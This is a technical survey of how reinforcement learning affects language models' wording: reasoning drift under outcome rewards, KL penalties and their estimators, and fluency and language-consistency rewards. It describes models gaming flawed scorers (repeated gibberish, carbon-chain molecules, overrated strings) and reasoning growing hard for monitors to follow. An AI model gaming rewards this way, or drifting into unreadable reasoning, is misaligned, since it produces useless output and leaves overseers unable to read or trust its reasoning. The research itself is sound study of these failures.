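Their first theorem is that drift has no upper limit under an outcome reward. The proof uses a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then the most likely correct answer. Mixing more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the average reward, but the drift grows without limit.

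The second theorem states that drift does have a finite limit in supervised fine-tuning, as long as the model never gets worse at predicting the example texts. The theorem assumes that the source of the examples could produce any text. A model that drifted far enough from human language would give some of these possible texts a probability close to zero, which would make its predictions worse.

According to the third theorem, for every limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher average reward. A policy with the maximum reward would always give the most likely correct answer. Human language gives other answers some probability, so this policy would have infinite drift. Mixing a little of this policy into the best policy within the limit raises the reward, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

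The theorem on unlimited drift covers any series of policies whose reward never falls, including series that no training method would produce. Sullivan and Koller accept that an outcome reward permits drift but does not cause it, and that some supervised runs can drift farther than some reward-trained ones. Drift under supervised training has a finite limit, but that limit could be enormous because it depends on the text for which human language and the source of the training examples differ most.

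The imagined policy also gets the right answer after any reasoning, which real models may be unable to do. To check this in their own trained models, Sullivan and Koller replaced the reasoning for one question with reasoning of similar length for another. The probability of the original answer fell in every case, by around 0.9 for reward-trained Qwen models and around 0.6 for Llama. The answers depended at least partly on the reasoning, so these models could not have changed it freely. But the reasoning only had to remain useful to the model, not to a human reader.

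### Certainty counted as drift

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the cap on reward that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The theorem does not support this, because drift as they define it has two parts. If *P* is human language, π the policy, *z* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the total for a given prompt is

$$D(P_{z,y}\,\|\,\pi_{z,y})=D(P_z\,\|\,\pi_z)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,D(P_{y|z}\,\|\,\pi_{y|z})$$

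The first term on the right measures change in the reasoning, and the second measures change in the answers that follow it. Suppose that after writing a certain piece of reasoning, people give the right answer 90 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 10 percent. The table shows the drift of a model that writes the same reasoning but gives the right answer more often.

| Model's chance of the right answer | Drift in the reasoning | Drift in the answers |
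|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 0 | 1.06 |

As the chance of error approaches zero, drift grows without limit even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same, and this is enough to satisfy the theorem.

Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. They argue that if a model keeps writing the usual faulty reasoning but then gives the right answer, the reasoning must have taken on a new meaning.

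But the model could also learn to write correct reasoning that people only occasionally produce. If 1 percent of human attempts contain a particular correct solution and the model writes it 99 percent of the time, the drift is about 4.5. That is seven times the 0.64 of the garbling policy in the previous section, although this model almost always writes a solution that a person could have written and other people could follow. Large drift by this measure can therefore come from unusually reliable text as well as from unreadable text.

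Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether readable reasoning earns less reward, and Sullivan and Koller ran none on this theorem. They cite a report that a penalty for mixing languages made one DeepSeek model easier to read but less accurate. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no such loss of accuracy when they kept a model's reasoning close to that of its starting version. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics together with a frozen copy of itself. A coin toss before each word decided which of the two would write it. The solution earned a reward if its answer was correct, and only the trainable model learned from it.

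Working alone, this model was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO. When the frozen copy wrote every other step, the pair kept 99.8 percent of the trained model's success rate over four attempts, compared with 94.3 percent after ordinary training. The model's solo reasoning was also slightly more predictable to the copy, with an average surprise of 0.118 per token instead of 0.129, though there was no difference on the AIME problems. Reasoning that is predictable to a copy of the starting model is not necessarily clear to people, but the result shows that reasoning can stay closer to the starting model's without losing accuracy.

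### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller tested whether outcome rewards lead to more drift than supervised training. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with each method, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

To estimate drift, they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. Three small instruction-tuned models read the first 0 to 90 percent of a solution, in steps of 10 percentage points, without the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the solution's own answer, even when that answer was wrong. Plotting the share of correct guesses against the percentage read gives one curve for reward training and one for supervised training, and the legibility figures in the table are the area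 between them. A negative number means the readers did worse with the reward-trained model's text.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer given | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer given | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
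| Legibility difference, versions matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's text harder to follow, but not Qwen's. Sullivan and Koller attribute this difference to how much each model had to learn. Before training, all three tended to answer the question and then continue with new questions of their own, and the grader counted only the last answer. Qwen often had the right answer already and mainly needed to learn to stop, which accounts for about two thirds of its improvement, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. The researchers conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that a model which only sharpens an existing skill should drift little.

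One solution from the reward-trained Llama model shows this drift. In the problem, Siobhan has 2 jewels fewer than Aaron, who has 25, and the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The equation is wrong, but the reward depended only on the final answer, which is correct.

In another test, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training read each run's text. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma runs were worse at reading one another's text than supervised runs were, even when matched for accuracy, which suggests that each run's language drifted in its own direction. For Qwen, however, the reward-trained runs were better at this than the supervised ones.

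Even with accuracy matched, the comparison doesn't establish that reward training made the text harder to follow. Supervised training used the solutions supplied with GSM8K, so it taught the models to set out their working clearly, and that alone could explain the difference. Measuring the models' legibility before fine-tuning would show whether reward training reduced it.

The novelty explanation also depends on a single model that already had the skill, Qwen, which differs from the other two in family, size and accuracy. A stronger test would train the same model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used only small models and one dataset, and that the drift they found was milder than in some frontier models.

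### The pull toward the starting model

Reward-trained models mostly still write recognisable language, though an outcome reward doesn't require it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a reason in *RL's Razor*. In *on-policy* training, a model learns from texts it has just written. Training can only make some of its outputs more likely and others less so, and therefore tends to find a successful policy near the starting one. Supervised training, by contrast, can pull the model toward text it would never have written.

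They first prove that discarding all failed texts and keeping the rest in proportion gives the closest distribution to the original that contains only successful texts. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with the new distribution as the first argument. In the ship example, this removes "sank" and leaves "came home" and "reached port" in a ratio of five to three. They then prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. The conditions include a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex family of policies, meaning that a blend of any two policies in the family is also in the family. Neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition.

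This conflicts with the equation from Sinha and colleagues, under which "came home" gradually displaces "reached port". The two analyses simplify the update differently. Filtering out failures preserves the ratio between the probabilities of successful outputs, while a plain gradient step on softmax scores does not, so neither proof establishes what a large network will do.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, with GRPO and no KL penalty. As the model improved at each new task, its results on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Supervised training achieved similar improvements only by making the model worse at older skills. On the science questions, the researchers also compared methods that do and don't learn from failed answers. In both cases, the on-policy methods, which train on the model's own text,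 stayed closer to the starting model, so the source of the text seems to be what matters.

These results are consistent with the drift in Llama and Gemma. If the starting model almost never succeeds, the nearest successful policy can still be far away, and the theorem does not bound that distance. Distance from the starting model also differs from distance from human language, since supervised training on human solutions can move a model far while making its text clearer. Shenfeld and colleagues measured retained skills, not readability, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

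### What a progress reward changes

A progress reward scores intermediate text, so changes in its wording can affect the reward. Whether this keeps the text close to human language depends on how the scorer measures progress.

If progress means a rise in the policy's own chance of success, the pressure toward readable wording is weak, because garbled reasoning earns as much as clear reasoning that helps the policy equally. In the method of Setlur and colleagues, a step earns credit only if a separate model, the prover, can use it. That should keep the text close to language the prover can interpret, much as writing with a frozen copy did for Jiao and colleagues, but not necessarily to language people understand.

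A learned judge could keep the text natural if it penalised strange wording, but its errors then affect every step. The judge that favoured ellipses and "conduct" scored each word separately, and it made the translations worse. Summing step scores likewise led to padding. A reward can also depend on only a small part of the text. The story reward of Tambwekar and colleagues, for example, used only the verb in each sentence.

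Progress rewards can also push the policy harder toward collapse. With a reward of 0 or 1, all successful texts tie. Adding graded step scores usually breaks these ties and leaves one text with the highest total, so the best policy would write only that text. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it preserves ties.

There is little evidence on how progress rewards affect wording. The theorems and experiment of Sullivan and Koller cover only outcome rewards. Pang and colleagues show that scores for individual words can distort a translation, but did not compare these scores with a single score from an equally good judge. Setlur and colleagues measured accuracy and variety, not readability. None of these studies ran the direct test, which is to train one model to the same success rate with an outcome reward alone and with several kinds of progress reward, then ask people to follow the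 reasoning.

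## Penalising distance from the reference model

A model that learns from its own text tends to stay near its starting point, but an outcome reward does nothing to keep it there. A KL penalty makes closeness part of the objective. For a given prompt, let *r*(*y*) be the return of a finished text *y*, π the policy and ρ the reference model. The trainer then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

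With a penalty coefficient of β, moving one unit of KL divergence farther from the reference model improves the objective only if it raises the average return by more than β.

### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}\qquad\text{with}\qquad Z=\sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/ρ(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels ρ and leaves

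$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

The best policy gives each text a probability proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Texts with equal rewards stay in their original proportions, so the policy no longer collapses onto one of them. As β approaches zero, the policy again concentrates on only the highest-scoring texts.

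Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The best policy is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. Reinforcement learning trains a network to approximate the posterior, but a developer could also sample from the reference model and discard unacceptable texts. The reading also distinguishes a bad target from a network's failure to match a good one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. A typical reward score isn't the logarithm of any known probability,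 so developers have to find β by trial and error.

### A worked example

Suppose a story has only three possible continuations. The reference model writes a plain one 70 percent of the time, a good one 29.9 percent of the time and gibberish 0.1 percent of the time. The scorer gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so it badly overrates the gibberish. The table shows how often the best policy writes each one.

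| | Plain | Good | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% |
| β = 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 90.5% |

With β at 1, the weights are 0.70, 0.299 × *e* = 0.81 and 0.001 × *e*³ = 0.02, which add up to 1.53, so the gibberish has a probability of 0.02/1.53, or 1.3 percent. With β at 0.25, the gibberish's reward advantage of 2 over the good continuation multiplies its odds relative to that continuation by *e*⁸, or about 3,000, which outweighs its being 299 times rarer under the reference model. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.35.

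As the penalty weakens, the share of good continuations rises from 30 to 67 percent and then falls to 9 percent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall when they trained generators against faulty judges. Here it happens even though the policy is optimal at every penalty strength.

### Adding progress rewards to the penalised objective

Potential-based shaping leaves this optimum unchanged. If every finished text has a potential of zero, shaping lowers every return by Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the prompt. Each weight and *Z* then contain the same extra factor, exp(−Φ(*s*₀)/β), which cancels.

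Any other progress reward that gives different texts different total bonuses changes the optimum. A total bonus of *b* multiplies a text's weight by exp(*b*/β). Suppose β is 1 and each mention of the chosen ending adds 0.5 to the bonus. If the good continuation mentions it once and the gibberish mentions it four times, the share of gibberish rises from 1.3 to 6.8 percent.

A small bonus may do no harm when there is no penalty, because it can leave the highest-scoring text unchanged. Adding a penalty makes the optimum a distribution over texts, and any difference in bonus between texts shifts that distribution. The shift can be large at the small penalty coefficients common in practice. When the coefficient β is 0.04, a leftover bonus of only 0.1 makes a text about 12 times as likely relative to the others.

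### From melodies to language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) made early use of the method in music. In *Sequence Tutor*, they trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They then rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, while penalising its distance from a frozen copy of itself. They considered the rules incomplete, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs.

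The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 percent to almost zero. In the two versions that listeners liked best, the share of notes in a motif rose from 6 to about 75 percent. A network trained on the rules alone moved so far from the original that its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the frozen copy, the same as notes chosen at random from the 38 possible actions.

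In 192 ratings, listeners preferred all three penalised versions to the original network. The test left out the network trained on rules alone, so it shows that the rules improved the melodies but not that the penalty did. One of the two favourites also used only part of the penalty, a reward for notes to which the frozen copy assigned high probability, without the entropy term that completes the KL divergence. The same kind of reward made the Wikipedia model described earlier loop, but here a 100-point deduction for excessive repetition discouraged this.

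Their second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters. The model could exploit the reward by repeating "N" or writing long chains of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues deducted reward for unusually short strings and long carbon chains. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30 to 36 percent, and the molecules became easier to synthesise, but one measure of their resemblance to drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The model favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, and the penalty for departing from the original network did little to discourage them because carbon is very common in that network's output.

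Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They asked people to choose the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage, and trained a reward model on the choices. Because the raters judged only style, the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also had to keep the text close to the kind the reward model had learned to score.

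Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence *D* near a target:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\qquad\quad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 15, the clipped error is 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. If the divergence is 9, β falls by 1 percent. The targets for total divergence over 24 tokens were 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text.

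A model trained without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, continued every opening with nearly the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this 99.97 percent likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy also produced gibberish, so keeping the output random isn't enough to keep it natural. A model trained with the penalty on 5,000 human comparisons wrote cheerful continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time.

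The formula describes the best policy, but in practice training can stop well short of it. After training on two million continuations, Ziegler and colleagues' policies earned clearly less reward than the best policy would at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

An accident in the same project showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty for unnatural language working. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write sexually explicit but coherent prose from any opening.

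The best penalty coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor human ratings at coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best ratings at 0.01 to 0.02.

### Computing the penalty token by token

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to estimate the divergence from sampled texts. The policy generates a text, and the policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every token in it. The estimate is the sum, over all tokens, of the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. This sum can be negative for a single text, but its average over the policy's texts equals the divergence.

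Many programs use other estimates, which vary less from sample to sample. In the earlier example, where training moved the probabilities of "home" and "on" from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the true divergence is 0.37. The three common estimates below use *p* for the policy's probability of the sampled word and *q* for the reference model's.

| Estimate | If the word is "home" | If the word is "on" | Average |
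|---|---|---|---|
| K1: ln(*p*/*q*) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| K2: ½ (ln(*p*/*q*))² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| K3: *q*/*p* − 1 + ln(*p*/*q*) | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

K1 and K3 estimate the divergence correctly on average, and K3 is never negative. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating either estimate can give the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports this mistake in several widely used open-source projects.

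A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, so that REINFORCE makes heavily penalised words less likely. Alternatively, it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and let the software differentiate it. Differentiating treats the sampled word as fixed, so it ignores that changing the policy also changes which words the policy samples.

The next table gives each version's average effect on the score of "home" relative to "on", with β and the step size both set to 1. The correct effect is −0.20, which moves the policy back toward even odds. The last column gives the findings of *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which tested four of the five versions on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

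| Version | Average change in the score of "home" | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K2 in the loss | −0.20 | Not tested |
| K3 in the loss | −0.40 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |

When K1 is in the loss, its slope averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3 in the reward pushes this policy farther from the reference model, because it heavily penalises the rare word "on", which the policy should write more often. K2 gives the correct slope in this example, although its value is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes combining the value of K3 with the slope of K2.

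GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, puts K3 in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) confirms Tang and Munos's result that this gives the slope of the divergence in the opposite order, with the reference model first. Tang and Munos show that the best policy is then different:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\rho(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 1, this formula gives gibberish 62 percent of the probability across the three continuations, compared with 1.3 percent under the intended penalty. In this order, the penalty for adding a rare text is small.

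The 62 percent applies only to a single choice among whole continuations. GRPO adds up the estimates token by token over text that the policy wrote, and the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts. Tang and Munos also point out that a penalty in the loss credits each token only with its own divergence. But an odd word can cause the two models to disagree about everything that follows. Putting K1 in the reward accounts for this, because the penalties on later tokens then count toward the earlier token's return.

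Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward also produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside its training. Llama's was 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. These tests don't show how much protection GRPO loses by using the other order, because they measured accuracy rather than the quality of the writing, and a checker of mathematical answers is less likely to overrate gibberish.

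### Novelty and gibberish cost the same

The penalty depends only on how improbable a text is under the reference model, and a useful discovery can be as improbable as nonsense. Suppose the reference model writes one particular correct solution once in a million attempts, that solution earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy writes the solution only 2 percent of the time with β at 0.1, but 99.8 percent of the time with β at 0.05. A piece of gibberish with the same reference probability and a mistaken reward of 1 would appear just as often at each β, so no value of β can favour the solution over the gibberish without a better reward.

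The best policy also keeps the reference model's faults wherever they don't affect the reward. If two endings earn the same reward and the reference model is three times as likely to produce the clichéd one, the best policy is too. In the music experiment, the third penalised version mixed the frozen network's probabilities directly into its own. It stayed closest to the original, but its melodies contained runs of repeated notes, and listeners liked them less than those of the other two versions. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the original network's strong tendency to repeat notes.

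A moderate penalty does not guarantee good prose either. The GPT-2 story model described earlier was trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but readers still preferred the untuned version's grammar.

### When a few rewards are enormous

The penalty can fail in a more extreme way if the scorer occasionally makes huge errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered rewards with *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of a reward above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. They proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model.

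Their construction makes only the texts with rewards above *t* more common and leaves almost all of the reference model's behaviour unchanged. If ordinary texts have an average reward of zero, raising the share of texts with rewards above 1,000 to 1 percent adds at least 10 to the average reward, and so does raising the share with rewards above 100,000 to 0.01 percent. The table compares the divergence for a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³, and a light tail, where it is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

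| Texts made more common | New share | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Reward above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the same gain while staying very close to the reference model by targeting rarer and larger errors. It writes normal text 99.99 percent of the time, so it is hardly more useful than the reference model, yet its average reward is high. With the light tail, the same gain still requires a distance of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

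To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best string they found was so improbable that writing it 1 percent of the time would create a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so extreme errors could still exist.

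Light tails alone don't make a scorer safe, because its errors can be concentrated in bad text. In the three-continuation example, the reward never exceeds 3, yet gibberish still comes to dominate the output. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this link between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not this one.

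### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

According to Lambert, most systems that train on human preferences still used a KL penalty as of 2026, generally with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Recipes for reasoning models have varied more. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long solutions moves far from its starting point anyway. Dropping it also removes the need to run a second model over every text.

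ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for unusually long training, kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty can otherwise dominate the updates and stop further learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average as its reference.

Resetting the reference weakens the penalty's protection. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies each output's weight by exp(*r*/β), so four stages with β at 1 end at the same policy as one stage with β at 0.25. In the worked example, this raises the share of gibberish from 1.3 to 90.5 percent, although each stage moves the policy only a limited distance. Resets are therefore safer with a reliable checker than with a learned judge, but even a reliable checker of answers doesn't protect the wording of the reasoning.

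The penalty's effect on accuracy varies. In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, smaller coefficients gave higher scores. In Sullivan and Koller's runs with ordinary GRPO, described earlier, accuracy was higher with a penalty than without one. Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, where the policy learns from texts written by versions of itself that are several updates old. A coefficient of only 0.005 helped stabilise training runs that were unstable without a penalty.

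Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, proposed weakening the penalty only where the reference model is unsure. They multiply each token's penalty by a measure of the reference model's certainty, raised to a chosen power:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities, and *H*<sub>max</sub> is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two of 16 possible tokens, its certainty is 0.75. With *k* at 10, the penalty at that position is about 6 percent of its normal size. The full penalty applies when the model puts all its probability on one token.

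The experiment used a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out its working. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning to add eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. The chance of getting these tokens right often fell back to its initial level with the ordinary penalty but stayed high with the weighted penalty, which made the model considerably more accurate.

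Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was small and that the method doesn't help where the reference model is confidently wrong. Stories pose a further difficulty because the method relies on uncertainty to mark the few places where the model must learn something new, and a story has many acceptable next words almost everywhere. The weighting would therefore relax the penalty through much of the text, including where odd wording could enter.

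## Other ways to keep text fluent

A KL penalty lowers the reward for improbable text after the policy has written it. Developers can also train on human text between reward updates, score fluency separately, limit the words the policy can choose, or stop training for the highest possible reward. They often combine these methods with the penalty, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

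### Human text between reward updates

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught a small recurrent network to bargain in English. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player valued the items differently and privately, with the full set worth 10 points to each, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The network first learned to imitate people from 5,808 negotiations. It then practised against a frozen version of itself and learned from its scores with REINFORCE.

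Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two partners because the messages drifted away from human language when both learned. They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reward updates.

Perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and the average score against the frozen imitation model rose from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The model tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. The supervised updates may have kept its wording human, but they did not make it bargain like a person. No version was tested without these updates, so how much they helped is unknown.

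Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, made the missing comparison for summaries. Their reward was ROUGE, a score for the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human one. They warned that a model can raise this score without writing more readable or relevant summaries, so they combined two losses:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{reward}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{supervised}}$$

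The first loss falls as the ROUGE score rises, and the second falls as the human summary becomes more probable. The weight *w* also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives the average human ratings.

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.76 | 7.14 |
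| ROUGE reward only | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward alone mainly hurt readability, and adding the supervised loss restored it. Combining the two did only slightly better than supervised training alone.

Supervised updates on human text reduce forward KL, which takes human text as the first distribution, whereas the usual KL penalty takes the policy as the first. Suppose a policy writes normally half the time and produces garbled text the other half. Every human text is then half as probable as before, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the supervised loss for a whole text, whatever its length. If the garbled share rises to 99.9 percent, the added loss is 6.9. A supervised term therefore mainly keeps the policy able to write like a person, and does less to stop it from also writing something else.

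InstructGPT used a variant with text from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to write from a large body of documents. The objective adds the log-probability of such documents to the reward and the KL penalty. OpenAI added this term because reward training had made the model worse at some public language benchmarks. The documents are not answers to the prompts used in reward training, so the term affects the wording of answers only indirectly, through the model's parameters. The term did not replace the KL penalty, since training with the term but without the penalty still led to poor ratings in the tests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

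### Rewards for staying in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, was trained from a base model with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The KL penalty used in training was weak because its coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates.

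For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. When DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward, mathematics results stayed about the same and programming results got slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

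The loss can be much larger in languages in which the model is weaker. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller DeepSeek models on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They compared three rewards. The first rewarded only correct answers. The "soft" reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the language of the question. The "strict" reward gave −1 to any response that was not entirely in that language. The table shows averages over the five languages after one round of training.

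| Reward | 1.5B model: right language | 1.5B model: correct answer | 7B model: right language | 7B model: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Correct answers only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Soft language reward | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Strict language reward | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |

The soft reward may have failed on the smaller model because switching to English raised accuracy enough to make up for the lost reward. Switching loses 0.1, and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.009, so switching increases the total reward if it raises accuracy by more than about 11 points. The difference in accuracy between the first and last rewards, a rough estimate of the gain from using English, is 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one. This explanation fits individual languages less well, since the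 smaller model also abandoned Portuguese, where the difference was only 7 points. Under the strict reward, switching never increases the total, because even a wrong answer in the right language receives a higher reward than a correct one in English.

The strict version also rewarded the reasoning. A judge model compared each solution with a correct English solution by the same model and scored how many intermediate results they shared. The model received this bonus only if its final answer was correct, so matching intermediate results was not enough. The bonus raised the smaller model's accuracy from 31.7 to 35.6 percent. With a weaker judge, the results were worse than with no bonus.

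Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy. After a second round of training, the models reached 42.7 and 61.8 percent. Both figures are higher than before training but lower than after one round of training on correct answers.

### How a model can exploit a fluency score

A language-consistency reward measures only which language the words are in. Suppose a model responds to a Ukrainian question with 200 words of reasoning in English, so its share of Ukrainian words is zero. Adding 800 words of Ukrainian small talk raises the share to 0.8 but makes the reasoning no easier for a Ukrainian reader to follow. The strict reward prevents this, but a language detector still doesn't check whether a sentence makes sense.

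A designer could instead score fluency by the text's log-probability under the reference model, but this favours the most predictable text over ordinary text. For example, the reference model gives the earlier ship endings "came home", "reached port" and "sank" probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, so their fluency scores are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If all three endings reach the goal, the best policy always writes "came home". The KL penalty avoids this because it also includes the policy's entropy, which keeps the three endings in their original proportions.

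Averaging the log-probability over tokens also rewards repetition, because a repeated sentence becomes easier to predict with each copy. This led the Wikipedia model of Rita and colleagues to write in loops. A model trained to score fluency avoids this flaw, but as with any reward model, fine-tuning can reinforce text that it wrongly scores highly.

### Limiting the next word

At any given step, most of the tokens in a model's vocabulary would make no sense. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing the unlikely ones during training. Its method, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), is a version of PPO that keeps a second copy of the policy and updates it only at intervals. At each step, the copy ranks the possible tokens, and the policy may sample only from the copy's *top-p* set, the smallest set of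 tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

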